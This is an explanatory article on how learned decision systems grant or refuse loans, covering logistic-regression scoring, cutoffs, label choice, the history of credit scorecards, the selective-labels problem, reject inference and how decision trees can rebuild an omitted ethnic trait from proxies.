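# How AI systems learn to grant or refuse loans and benefits

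## How a learned system turns past cases into decisions

Banks, welfare offices, tax authorities and hospitals make yes-or-no decisions about very large numbers of people, and many of them use a computer program to help. In some programs, an official wrote the rule, such as that only households below a certain income qualify. In others, software worked out the rule from records of past cases by finding what the people who repaid a loan (or cheated, or fell ill) had in common. This second kind of program is a learned decision system. Lenders were among the first to use such systems, with the credit scorecards of the 1950s. The newest versions are language models that read an application and write out a verdict.

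*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, distinguishes fully automatic decisions from partly automatic ones, where a person such as a bank employee decides after looking at the program's assessment. Many of the risks are similar in both cases, because staff who lack the time or skill to disagree with the program tend to accept its recommendation.

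The example below uses one small loan to show how the whole process works. The lender and numbers are invented, but most banks use this method.

### From a person to a score

Suppose the lender records how many payments each applicant missed in the past year and whether the applicant's debts are high relative to income (1 for yes, 0 for no). Facts like these that the system may use are called *features*.

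Real lenders hold far more records, though a model can be built from only a few kinds of information in them. Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026), in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, studied 307,127 borrowers of the Danish lender Nykredit and built their features from only the type, balance and credit limit of each account. Balance plus limit gives the borrower's available funds, and a negative sum means the account is overdrawn. Danish lenders usually reduce such records to monthly figures, which hide whether somebody spends the month's budget on the first banking day or spreads it out. Brunholm and colleagues kept the daily figures, and their model predicted default better than an ordinary one. The choice of features therefore determines which differences between people a model can use.

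For every past borrower, the lender also records a 1 if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within a year, and a 0 otherwise. This recorded outcome is called the *label*, and the system's task is to predict it for people whose outcome is not yet known.

The model that links the two is logistic regression, still the industry standard for estimating default, according to Brunholm and colleagues. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant:

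z = −3 + 0.9 × missed payments + 1.0 × high debt

Since z can be any number at all, a second formula squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Ana, an applicant, has missed one payment and has low debt, so z is −2.1 and p is about 11%. Ben has also missed one payment but has high debt, so z is −1.1 and p is about 25%. These probabilities are their *scores*. An applicant with no missed payments and low debt would score about 5%. Each further missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.9, or roughly 2.5.

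Ana's 11% describes people who share Ana's two features, so the score would be the same if Ana had missed the payment because a bank card expired on holiday. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a very skilled driver who pays a high insurance premium on a bright red sports car because other owners of such cars crash a lot. More features would help that driver, but only by changing which other people the driver is compared with.

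### Where the weights come from

The 0.9 and the 1.0 come from *training*, a procedure that starts with arbitrary weights (usually zero, which gives everybody a score of 50%) and adjusts them until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. This account follows *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook.

"As well as they can" needs a measure. A *loss function* is a formula for how wrong a prediction was; despite the name it has nothing to do with money the lender loses. Logistic regression uses the log loss, in which y is the label and ln the natural logarithm:

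log loss = −[ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

For any one person, one of the two terms in this formula is zero. If Ana were a past borrower with a score of 11% and had repaid, the loss would be −ln(0.89), about 0.12. If Ana had defaulted, it would be −ln(0.11), about 2.2. A defaulter with a score of 1% would add about 4.6. Scores near 0% or 100% add a large loss when they are wrong, which keeps the model's scores from drifting to those extremes.

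Training lowers the total loss in small steps. For one past case the step is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × (p − y) × feature

The learning rate is a small number, here 0.1, that someone picks in advance. Ben is a past borrower who defaulted, so his label is 1, and the prediction minus the label is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. Both of Ben's features equal 1, so both weights rise by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, to 0.975 and 1.075. The constant, which behaves like the weight of a feature that is always 1, rises from −3 to −2.925. The next applicant with the same features as Ben scores 29% instead of 25%.

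If Ben had repaid, the difference would have been 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. Both weights and the constant would have dropped by 0.025, and an identical applicant would then score 24%. A default moves the weights three times as far as a repayment here because the prediction was three times as far off. A low-debt borrower doesn't change the debt weight, because the step for that weight is multiplied by the borrower's debt feature, which is zero.

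The system learns only by adjusting its weights, and the arithmetic takes no account of what a feature means. Jurafsky and Martin work through the first step for a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, using the numbers of positive and negative words as features. Their example uses one favourable review with three positive words and two negative ones. After a single step from zero, the weights are 0.15 for positive words and 0.1 for negative words. Negative words now count in a film's favour because the favourable review happened to contain two of them. Further reviews should correct this, but the correction depends on their labels, and labels with the same slant would not provide it.

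With logistic regression, the total loss has a single lowest point, and training moves the weights toward it. At that point, the steps from individual cases cancel out. For the debt feature, this means that the scores of all high-debt borrowers in the training data add up to the number of them whose label is 1. If 200 of 1,000 such borrowers are labeled as having fallen 90 days behind, the scores of all 1,000 sum to 200. The model's average score for this group therefore matches the average of the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

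### From a score to a yes or no

A score is not yet a decision. The lender needs a *cutoff*, the score at which approval turns into refusal, and it can work one out from money. Let G be the gain on a loan that the borrower repays and L the loss on one that goes bad. The expected profit from approving somebody is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is above zero exactly when p is below G / (G + L). With G = 1,000 and L = 5,000 the cutoff is 1,000 / 6,000, or 16.7%. Lending to Ana brings an expected profit of about 345, and lending to Ben an expected loss of about 498. The lender approves Ana and refuses Ben.

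Ben had a 75% chance of repaying. Refusing him follows directly from the unequal stakes, though it often strikes people as odd. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the paper usually cited for the general version of this formula, likewise explains that blocking a large credit card payment can be rational even when the payment is most likely legitimate.

A lender that doesn't choose a cutoff can easily end up with the wrong one. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the popular programming library scikit-learn, warns that the software's default cutoff of 50% is most likely not the best choice for the task at hand. At 50%, the invented lender would approve both Ben and an applicant with two missed payments and high debt, whose score is 45% and on whom it should expect to lose about 1,700.

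The way a lender records costs can also shift the cutoff. Researchers often test credit models on a set of German loan data that assigns these costs: 5 for approving a bad borrower, 1 for refusing a good one, and 0 for the other two cases. Elkan objects that refusing a customer leaves the bank's cash unchanged, whether or not that customer would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. This error doesn't affect the decisions here, since the cutoff is one in six either way. But a closely related error does affect them. If the lender records a gain of 1,000 when it approves a good borrower and a loss of the same 1,000 when it refuses one, it counts that sum twice. This raises the cutoff to 2,000 / 7,000, or 28.6%, and Ben gets the loan.

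The method assumes that the scores are true probabilities. Perello Nieto's *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* lists this as a condition and adds that in practice people use estimates. If one in five people like Ana default, the lender loses 200 on average each time it follows the formula. Hard times can make the scores too low. Suppose 8% of borrowers defaulted in the years that supplied the training data and 16% do now, while defaulters and repayers each look the way they did before. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability from one base rate (the share of a population that has the outcome) to another. It raises Ana's 11% to about 21%, which is above the cutoff.

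### Changing the label, then the loss

The 90-day threshold for default is mostly a convention. According to *Simulation-based optimisation of the timing of loan recovery across different portfolios* (2020), banks used three missed payments as a pragmatic definition of default long before international banking rules adopted it, and the threshold can range from 30 to 180 days depending on the lender's analysis and its managers' discretion. *A Markov Chain approach to determine the optimal performance period* (2011) reports that the earliest scorecards had a simpler target, which was whether the customer would ever be 30 days late in the next six months. The most widely used credit scores today predict whether a consumer will fall 90 days behind within two years.

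The convention exists because lenders want a point of no return, past which most late accounts stay late, according to *A procedure for loss-optimising default definitions across simulated credit risk scenarios* (2019). Figures in *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) suggest that 90 days comes fairly close. About 93% of borrowers who had already reached that mark were 90 days late at some time in the following eight quarters, compared with 22% of other borrowers.

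Suppose the lender retrains its model on the same borrowers and features, but the label is now 1 for anyone who was ever 30 days late instead of 90. Everyone who reached 90 days was also 30 days late, so there are more 1s than before and the scores go up, though not necessarily evenly. People who are a month late may often be disorganised, while people who are three months late are more often out of money. In that case, the model would give more weight to missed payments and less to debt. Suppose the new model is z = −2.4 + 1.3 × missed payments + 0.6 × high debt. Cara, a third applicant, has high debt and has never missed a payment.

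| Applicant | Score, 90-day label | Decision | Score, 30-day label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: one missed payment, low debt | 11% | approve | 25% | refuse |
| Ben: one missed payment, high debt | 25% | refuse | 38% | refuse |
| Cara: no missed payments, high debt | 12% | approve | 14% | approve |

Ana loses the loan. She was a slightly better risk than Cara and is now a much worse one. A new label can therefore change which kind of person a lender favours, as well as how strict the lender is overall. In this example, it favours people who pay on time over people with little debt.

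The cutoff in this table is arguably out of date, because L was the average loss on a borrower who fell three months behind, and many people who are one month late eventually pay. If the average loss behind a 30-day label is only 2,000, the cutoff rises to 33.3% and Ana qualifies again. Keeping L at 5,000 treats a loan that is one month late as if it were lost. This problem seems to occur in practice. The 2020 paper on loan recovery notes that analysts choosing a point of default do not normally consider its financial consequences.

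If we return to the 90-day label and change only L, the lender's decisions still change. With good collateral, such as a car that is easy to sell, the loss on a bad loan might be 2,000. The cutoff is again 33.3%, and this time Ben, at 25%, gets the loan. With no collateral and a loss of 10,000, the cutoff falls to 9.1%, and the lender turns down all three applicants. The model's weights and scores are the same in both cases, so inspecting the model alone would reveal little about why the lender refused Ana.

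Real labels are more complex than a count of days late. Brunholm and colleagues use a label, based on European banking guidelines, that is 1 if any of several events happens within 12 months. These include a payment more than 90 days late, bankruptcy, a write-off by the lender, and a sale of the debt at a material loss. The last two are actions by the bank, so the label partly records how the bank treated the borrower. Compound definitions are also hard to explain. If a bad customer is one who was 30 days late six times in 12 months, an analyst asked what makes a customer bad can do little except recite the definition.

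### Other places a rule can come from

The lender could instead have written a rule by hand to refuse anyone with both a missed payment and high debt. That rule would have approved Ana and Cara and refused Ben, as the 90-day model does. The difference is that a person chose the rule's conditions and can be asked why, and the rule does not change until a person rewrites it.

Jurafsky and Martin call hand-written rules fragile when circumstances change and hard to get right when features interact. In software, the rules can also be absurdly literal. Barocas and colleagues describe a program without machine learning that decided who should receive a state-provided caregiver. One of its questions was whether the person had any foot problems, and an assessor answered no for someone whose foot had been amputated.

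The learned rules described so far predict an outcome. A system can also learn to *imitate* past human decisions. The lender only has to replace the label "fell 90 days behind" with "the loan officer refused", and can keep the features, the log loss and the training step. Ben's score would then be the probability that the officers would have refused someone like him. The label no longer records whether such people repay, and G and L have no natural role.

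In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places developed a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years as training data. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the earlier selectors apparently had. By the standard used in training, the program succeeded, because it matched its labels, which were the earlier selectors' decisions. Imitation can also go wrong when a model reproduces people's decisions without their reasoning. Barocas and colleagues describe an essay-grading model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. Its marks may agree quite well with teachers' marks, because good writers tend to know more words, but it doesn't check the logic or the facts.

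A system can also learn to maximize a *reward*, a number it receives after each decision. The lender might set the reward at 1,000 for a loan that is repaid, −5,000 for one that is not and 0 for a refusal, then have software search for the rule that earns the highest total. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial on card fraud, describes the task as finding the policy with the largest gain when each payment must be approved or blocked before anyone knows whether it was fraudulent. Elkan gives example values for a payment of x dollars. Approving the payment earns 2% of x if it is legitimate and loses all of x if it is fraudulent. Blocking a fraudulent payment gains $20 because it may prevent more fraud, and blocking a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer.

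With those numbers, the best policy approves a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is below about 15%, and a $1,000 payment only if it is below about 4%. Nobody has to set these cutoffs by hand, but somebody had to decide that an annoyed customer costs $20, and a figure of $200 would lead to quite different decisions at the till. A later section covers the further complications of systems that learn from rewards by trial and error over long runs of decisions.

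### The label and the goal

The training step contains a score, a label, a feature and a learning rate, and it moves the score toward the label. The lender's *goal*, meaning what it wants from its decisions, is not included unless someone adds it. That goal might be profit, and perhaps also keeping a small town's shops in business or staying out of court.

The label can differ from what the lender wants, even if the lender cares only about money. A borrower who pays six weeks late, owes a fee for it, and then repays everything is a profitable customer. The 90-day label counts this case as a success and the 30-day label counts it as a failure, and training adjusts the weights to fit whichever label is used. A borrower who repays the whole loan after a month counts as a success under both labels but brings in almost no interest.

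Labels often miss the goal because organisations use whatever data they have on file. Barocas and colleagues call such a label a target of convenience. A university that admitted applicants by their predicted grades would favour people who pick easy courses, and its admissions officers also want other things, such as students with varied interests who will contribute to the university. An organisation can try to combine several aims into one label, but Barocas and colleagues think such composites soon become unwieldy and rarely get a proper debate.

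Barocas and colleagues see some benefit in having to name a target, because a committee that writes rules can leave its purpose vague. They cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which rank veterans above households that spend a very large share of their income on rent, although helping those households seems closer to the basic aim of housing assistance. The authorities may have intended this, but they seldom said so. Choosing a target for a learned system would have forced them to state their purpose. The point is fair, but stating the target only helps people who can find out what it is, and applicants rarely can.

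Even if the label matches the lender's goal exactly, customers may still object to the goal itself, and replacing the label would not address their objection.

In the loan example, someone can build the goal into the system by picking a different label, withholding a feature, revising G and L, adding a condition on top of the cutoff, or making certain errors count for more during training. But someone has to notice the gap first, and the records will not always show it, because only people who received a loan have a repayment label. Ben was refused, so the next round of training will include no outcome for him, and the lender will not learn whether the refusal was a mistake.

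## Credit scorecards and the outcomes nobody saw, from 1941

Statistical lending has had the problem of Ben's missing outcome since it began. In 1941 the economist David Durand published a study of who repays instalment loans. Most academic accounts treat it as the first use of statistics to choose borrowers. Durand warned that the records left out everyone the lenders had turned away.

### Comparing good loans with bad ones

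Lenders of the time judged applicants largely by experience and intuition. For *Scope and Purpose of the Study* (Durand, 1941), 126 bankers listed the facts, other than income, that they considered important. Stability of employment ranked first, ahead of past payment record and character and reputation. To check such opinions, Durand obtained about 7,200 loan applications from 37 lenders, who had sorted them into good and bad loans.

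One New England bank supplied 100 good loans and 100 bad ones. *How Risks Can Be Studied* (Durand, 1941) breaks them down by how long the borrower had worked in the same occupation:

| Years in occupation | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Bad share ÷ good share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 22.2% | 30.0% | 1.4 |
| 3 to 6 | 19.2% | 30.0% | 1.6 |
| 6 to 10 | 13.1% | 18.0% | 1.4 |
| 10 or more | 45.5% | 22.0% | 0.5 |

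If 2% of all the bank's loans go bad, Durand's estimate for borrowers with less than three years in their occupation is 2% × 1.4, or 2.8%. Borrowers with less than ten years in their occupation account for 78% of the bad loans and 54.5% of the good ones. Durand called the difference, 23.5, the efficiency index and used it to measure how useful the feature was. A feature that separated good loans from bad ones perfectly would score 100. Most features scored below 20, so 23.5 was a respectable result, but a bank that required ten years in an occupation would have lost more than half its business.

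The bankers were right about stable employment, but they had almost completely disregarded sex and length of time at the same address, both of which turned out to be fairly important. According to *Summary of Findings* (Durand, 1941), several credit executives were surprised that women were considerably better risks than men, and suspected that some other difference explained this.

Durand also combined the features into formulas that rated the applicant as a whole, but expected them to interest students of statistics more than lenders. Only trained mathematicians could follow the formulas, which also left out the applicant's past payment record because Durand had no data on it.

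### Points that a clerk could add up

According to Poon's *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (2007), it is unclear how much Durand influenced practice. Several firms seem to have developed scoring independently. The version that spread came from Fair, Isaac & Company, the firm behind today's FICO score. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac, who founded the firm in California in 1956, wrote to fifty large lenders about scoring, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. It had its first scorecards in 1958 and a system for all 800 of its offices by 1960.

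The clerks who used the cards had no calculators. They could add on the spot, but multiplying was harder, so Fair, Isaac needed a model in which the clerk looked up a number for each answer and added up the numbers.

The invented lender's model from the previous section can be written as such a card. By a common convention, 20 extra points double the odds of repayment, so a weight of 1 in the logistic regression is worth 20 / ln 2, or about 29 points. High debt, with its weight of 1.0, lowers an applicant's score by 29 points, and a missed payment, with a weight of 0.9, lowers it by 26.

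| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | none | 52 |
| | one | 26 |
| | two or more | 0 |
| Debt relative to income | low | 48 |
| | high | 19 |

An applicant with no missed payments and low debt gets 100 points, and the model's estimated odds of repayment are about 20 to 1. The lender's cutoff of 16.7% corresponds to odds of 5 to 1. Each halving of the odds takes off 20 points, and 20 to 1 halved twice is 5 to 1, so the cutoff is 60 points. Ana has 74, Cara has 71 and Ben has 45, so the decisions are the same as before.

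Unlike the formula, the card sorts answers into bands and gives everyone in a band the same points, so an applicant with five missed payments does no worse than one with two. The analyst chooses where the bands begin and end. In Durand's table, borrowers with three to six years in their occupation look slightly worse than those with under three, perhaps only because the sample is small. An analyst would probably merge the bands below ten years, and nine years in an occupation would then earn the same points as nine weeks.

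Managers set the cutoff. According to Poon, they could use it to make as many loans as before with fewer defaults, or to make more loans at the old default rate.

### Who counts as a bad borrower

Before anyone can calculate a scorecard, somebody has to sort past borrowers into good and bad. Durand asked commercial banks to call a loan bad if it was more than 90 days late, if a co-signer had paid after the bank demanded it, if the bank had taken legal action or if it had written the loan off. Not all the banks did so. Loans that were merely late, with no further action by the bank, made up 2% of one bank's bad sample and 90% of another's. The banker who sent the second sample explained that really bad loans were scarce, that many of the loans he sent were less than 90 days late, and that many of the borrowers could still have got another loan. A scorecard trained on this sample would refuse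 people the bank was willing to keep as customers.

Some of the reasons were more mundane. One car finance company lacked the space to store records of paid-off loans, so it filled up its sample of good loans with ones that were still running and had not yet gone bad. Analysts at Fair, Isaac had a similar problem because they compared each application with the state of the account at a later date, and an account that was good on that date could go bad a few months afterwards.

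The analysts photographed handwritten ledger cards in loan offices, and women working at home for a few cents per application coded the photographs. A former coder told Poon that this took interpretation, because lenders did not write in plain English that somebody had been 30 days late three times. Every lender kept its log differently. The labels in these early scorecards therefore depended partly on how the coders interpreted the ledgers.

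Some of Durand's lenders graded customers A if they paid promptly, B if they repaid with occasional delays, and C if the loan ended in court, repossession or a write-off. Durand allowed an analyst to count as good either every loan that was not bad or only the clearly exemplary ones. Scorecard builders have often used the narrower definition and dropped the in-between cases as indeterminate.

Suppose a lender has 800 A borrowers, 120 B borrowers and 80 C borrowers. The share of bad loans is 8% if the B borrowers count as good, 20% if they count as bad and 9.1% if the analyst drops them. Dropping them still affects future applicants like them, who will get a score anyway. If people with irregular wages often pay late and also default more often than others, the model may score the late payers close to the C borrowers, because it has no B labels to correct it. The scorecard will also do better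 in tests than in use, because its builders have removed the cases that are hardest to classify.

### The rules of the 1970s, and Capon's objection

American rules against discrimination in lending gave scorecards a legal definition in the 1970s. It is part of Regulation B, which carries out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

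- Its data come from comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate applicants with respect to the lender's legitimate business interests, such as low losses on bad debts.
- Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it stops predicting well.

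Any other way of evaluating applicants counts as judgmental, including a scorecard that fails these conditions. The difference matters mainly for age. According to the Federal Reserve (2010), lenders may not use race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any scoring system, but they may use age in one that meets the definition. The ban on using sex meant lenders could no longer act on Durand's finding about women, even though doing so would have helped women get loans.

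These conditions concern how well a system predicts repayment, and do not require anyone to explain why a feature predicts it. In 1982 the business scholar Noel Capon attacked the whole practice mainly for this reason in *Credit Scoring Systems: A Critical Analysis*. He objected that the systems used any characteristic that correlated with repayment, without explaining how it affected a person's ability or willingness to pay, so an applicant could be refused a loan because of a fact that had nothing to do with money.

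Defenders of scorecards answered that the cards predicted repayment better than loan officers did. This is a serious point, because an officer's hunch may be no better justified than a correlation, and the gains Poon describes are what one would expect if the cards were better. But it does not fully answer Capon, who was asking what a lender owes the applicant as well as what works. It is also hard to compare scorecards fairly with loan officers, because loan records include the officers' mistakes in approving people who defaulted but not their successes in refusing people who would have defaulted. A test on past loans alone is therefore biased against the officers.

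### How a risky feature comes to look safe

The same gap in the records can reverse a feature's apparent effect. Suppose loan officers have handled 2,000 applications, half from people in steady jobs and half from people who have just started new ones. The officers are wary of new jobs and approve these applicants only if a former employer vouches for them. Nobody records whether an applicant had a reference.

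| | Steady job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 900 | 200 |
| Defaults among the approved | 72 (8%) | 10 (5%) |
| Refused | 100 | 800 |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 28 (28%) | 290 (36%) |
| Default rate if everybody had received a loan | 10% | 30% |

No real lender could fill in the last two rows. Among the approved loans, the default rate is 5% for new jobs and 8% for steady ones, so a model trained on those loans gives people extra points for having just changed jobs. The rate for new jobs is lower because the officers were so careful about which of those applicants they approved. Suppose the lender now dismisses its officers and approves everybody with a new job. With the stakes from the previous section (a gain of 1,000 on a good loan and a loss of 5,000 on a bad one), it expects to earn 700 per loan but loses 800.

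Durand ran into a milder case. *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (Durand, 1941) reports that income had virtually no relation to risk in the samples of cash loans, which Durand called perhaps the most surprising result of the study. This was partly because lenders required a minimum income, so the samples contained hardly any very poor people. Data on some two million loans from the Household Finance Corporation fit this explanation. Borrowers with incomes of $50 a month or less received 0.7% of the loans but accounted for 1.6% of those the company wrote off.

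Durand concluded that a weak result for a feature was a reason for lenders not to stress it further, but not a reason to stress it less. The formulas were limited in the same way: they could remove more people from a group lenders had already screened, but were little help in deciding which refused applicants deserved a loan. To learn that, Durand suggested making some experimental loans or studying a lender with looser standards.

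*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, stated the problem in general form and gave it the name *selective labels*. It describes settings where a person's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome, and where that person may have used information missing from the data. Bail is a typical example, because a judge can find out whether a defendant will skip court only by releasing the defendant. Welfare offices have the same problem, since they learn about fraud mainly in the cases they investigate.

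Lakkaraju and colleagues also proposed a way to compare a model with human decision makers despite the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender assigns applications to officers at random, and a lenient officer approves 90 of every 100 while a strict one approves 70. The lender takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, which all have outcomes, and removes the 20 that the model scores as riskiest. It can then compare defaults among the remaining 70 with defaults among the strict officer's 70, without guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid. The method cannot evaluate a model that would approve more people than the lenient officer did, and it depends on random assignment, which many lenders do not use.

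### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders more often try to estimate what the refused applicants would have done, which the industry calls *reject inference*. How well this works depends largely on whether the labels are *missing at random*, meaning that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features would have defaulted equally often. The labels in the table are not missing at random, because among people with new jobs the default rate is 5% for those approved and 36% for those refused.

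The simplest method is *extrapolation*, in which the lender trains a model on approved loans and applies it to everybody. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is valid for a model such as logistic regression if labels are missing at random. That assumption is plausible where software has made every past decision from recorded features alone, but it fails when officers overrule the software for reasons they do not record. Even without such overrides, the lender has to assume that the pattern among approved applicants also holds for kinds of people it has never approved.

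*Reweighting* makes some approved borrowers count for more, so that the training data resemble the full set of applicants. The lender in the table approved one in five people with new jobs, so each approved person with a new job now counts five times. The weighted data contain 1,000 people with new jobs, and their default rate is still 5%. The estimated rate for all applicants falls from 7.5% to 6.5%, while the true figure is 20%. Reweighting corrects the mix of applicants, but it also requires labels to be missing at random, and here it makes the overall estimate worse.

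The economist James Heckman devised a method in 1979 for cases in which the selection depends on something the data leave out. The version for yes-or-no outcomes has two equations:

approve if a·x + u > 0

default if b·x + v > 0

Here x is the recorded features, a and b are their weights, and u and v are everything unrecorded that affects approval and default, respectively. If a good reference makes approval more likely and default less likely, the correlation between u and v, ρ, is negative. Among approved applicants, the average of v is then ρ × λ, where λ is larger the harder it was to get approved. λ is about 0.2 at an approval rate of 90%, as for steady jobs, and 1.4 at 20%, as for new jobs. The method therefore corrects about seven times as much for new jobs, which is the right direction.

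The values of λ come from assuming that u and v follow a normal distribution. In practice, the lender also needs a fact that affects approval but not repayment, such as which officer was on duty. Without one, the estimate of ρ depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

In *self-labelling*, the lender assigns labels to the refused applicants and retrains the model with them included. If it uses the existing model and a cutoff, it labels all 800 refused applicants with new jobs as good, because the model puts their risk at 5%. The default rate for new jobs then drops to 1%, which reinforces the original error. If the lender instead assumes that every refused applicant is bad, the rate rises to 81%. A compromise called *parceling* divides refused applicants into score ranges and assigns bad labels at random, at a rate the analyst chooses for each range. It gives the right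 answer if the analyst happens to choose 36%, but the lender's records provide no basis for choosing that number.

David Hand and William Henley made essentially this argument in a 1993 paper, *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* The features of refused applicants show what kind of people they were but contain no information about whether they would have repaid. Every default rate from 1% to 81% is compatible with the same records, so choosing one of them requires an assumption or new data. Hand and Henley did not rule out success. An assumption may be true, but the lender cannot check it against the approved loans.

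### A test on loans granted at random

Checking it requires knowing how loans turned out for people the lender would normally refuse, and few researchers have had that data. Kozodoi and colleagues got it from the online lender Monedo, which gave them data on 39,579 approved and 18,047 refused applications for small loans in Spain, and on 1,967 loans it had approved at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three consecutive months. By that definition, 39% of the normally approved loans and 66% of the random ones were bad.

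These figures are not quite consistent. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants had defaulted, the bad rate for approved and refused applicants combined would have been only 58%. Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applications, so the data probably omit many of the refusals, though the random loans may also come from a different period.

The researchers trained models with each method, selected the applicants each model scored as safest, and counted the bad loans among those applicants in the random sample. The figures are averages over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

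| How the training treats refused applicants | Bad loans among those the model approves |
|---|---|
| Labels them all bad | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model, both equations estimated together | 30.2% |
| Labels them with the existing model and a cutoff | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Ignores them | 23.9% |
| Heckman-type model, estimated in two steps | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Labels only selected cases (the researchers' own method) | 22.1% |

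Most of the established methods did about as well as ignoring the refused applicants, and some did much worse. The researchers' own method first discards refused applicants who are either very unlike the approved ones or nearly identical to them. A simple model then labels only the cases with the most extreme scores, and marks more of them bad than good. This lowered the bad rate by 1.8 percentage points, a modest gain measured at a single lender with a very high default rate.

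Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so its labels were more likely to be missing at random. This may be why the Heckman models helped little. In the researchers' simulations, a Heckman model did better only when a hidden feature had overridden more than 20% of the decisions. That share would be extreme for an automated lender, but perhaps not for one with officers like those in the table.

Including refused applicants helped more when the researchers tested a model than when they trained one. In a simulation, a test on approved loans alone predicted a bad rate of about 1%, but the true rate was 21%. The researchers propose including refused applicants in the test, drawing random labels for them using the probabilities from an earlier scorecard, and averaging the result over many draws. Although the earlier scorecard was imperfect, this method cut the typical error in the predicted bad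 rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3 on Monedo's data. The researchers estimated that better testing raised the return on each dollar lent by up to 5.7 cents, compared with up to 2.1 cents for better training.

### Conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes are

A lender can also avoid guessing by drawing only conclusions that hold whatever the missing outcomes would have been. In the table, 828 of the 1,000 applicants with steady jobs received a loan and repaid it. A rule that refuses all 1,000 is therefore wrong in at least 82.8% of cases, regardless of what the other applicants would have done. For applicants with new jobs, the same reasoning shows only that refusing all of them is wrong in between 19% and 99% of cases.

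Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this reasoning to a lender or regulator that cares about two groups. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group, and unfairness by the difference between the groups' approval rates. Approval rates do not depend on repayment, so the missing outcomes affect only the measurement of accuracy. They derive a test of whether an existing rule could be among the best available, meaning that no other rule does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another. If the observed data rule this out, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

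That matters in law, because a firm may have to abandon a practice if a less discriminatory one would serve its interests as well. The draft of October 2026 is theoretical, and applications to real data are still in progress. Liu and colleagues can identify the full set of best rules exactly only if labels are missing at random and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The lender in the table would not meet the second condition even if it started recording references, because its officers never approved anyone who had a new job and no reference.

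## Machine learning in lending and the criteria it finds, from the 2000s

Fair, Isaac's scorecards added up points because clerks could not multiply on the spot. Computers removed that limit, but logistic regression still added up the features, giving each a fixed weight regardless of the applicant's other answers. The methods that spread from the 2000s, mainly neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, let the effect of one feature depend on the others. They usually predict better, and nobody has to choose which features to combine.

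### How trees find combinations nobody listed

A *decision tree* splits past borrowers into two groups with a question, such as whether they rent, then keeps splitting each group with further questions. At each step, the software tries many questions and keeps the one that best separates borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. Everyone in the same final group gets that group's default rate as a score.

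One tree is a crude predictor, so lenders combine hundreds. A *random forest* builds each tree from a random sample of cases and features, then averages the trees' scores. *Gradient boosting*, the method used by the popular program XGBoost, builds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the differences between the labels and the earlier trees' combined scores. A *neural network* passes the features through layers of small formulas, many of them similar to logistic regression. Each layer's results are the features for the next layer.

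An analyst could add a combination of features to a scorecard by hand, for example by giving renters with new jobs their own line, but had to think of it first. Fifty yes-or-no features make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and tree software searches through these automatically. It can use the same labels and log loss as before, so any gap between the label and the lender's goal remains.

### Rebuilding a trait the data leave out

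Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and half belong to an ethnic group that loan officers used to treat badly. The officers refused 30% of the group and 10% of everybody else, with no good reason for the difference. The lender now trains a model to imitate these decisions. It leaves out ethnicity and uses only the applicant's district and whether they rent or own their home. The table shows how many applicants of each kind belong to the group.

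| | Renters | Owners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 of 250 | 50 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
| South | 50 of 250 | 200 of 250 | 250 of 500 |
| All | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |

Neither feature alone predicts ethnicity, because half the people in each district belong to the group, as do half the renters and half the owners. The officers therefore refuse 20% of applicants in every row and column. A points card can only add one number for the district and another for the home, so it gives everybody a score of 20%.

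A decision tree that splits applicants by district and then by whether they rent or own their home produces four sets of people. The officers refused 26% of northern renters and southern owners, and 14% of the others. The tree scores applicants by these rates, so its scores in effect indicate who probably belongs to the group. (With numbers this evenly balanced, the software would not make the first split, because that split alone would not improve its predictions. Real data are never this even, and a slight imbalance is enough for the software to make the split.) More features make the inference more accurate. If 80% of the group and 20% of other people have some third feature, unrelated to the first two within each population, then 94% of the northern renters who have it belong to the group.

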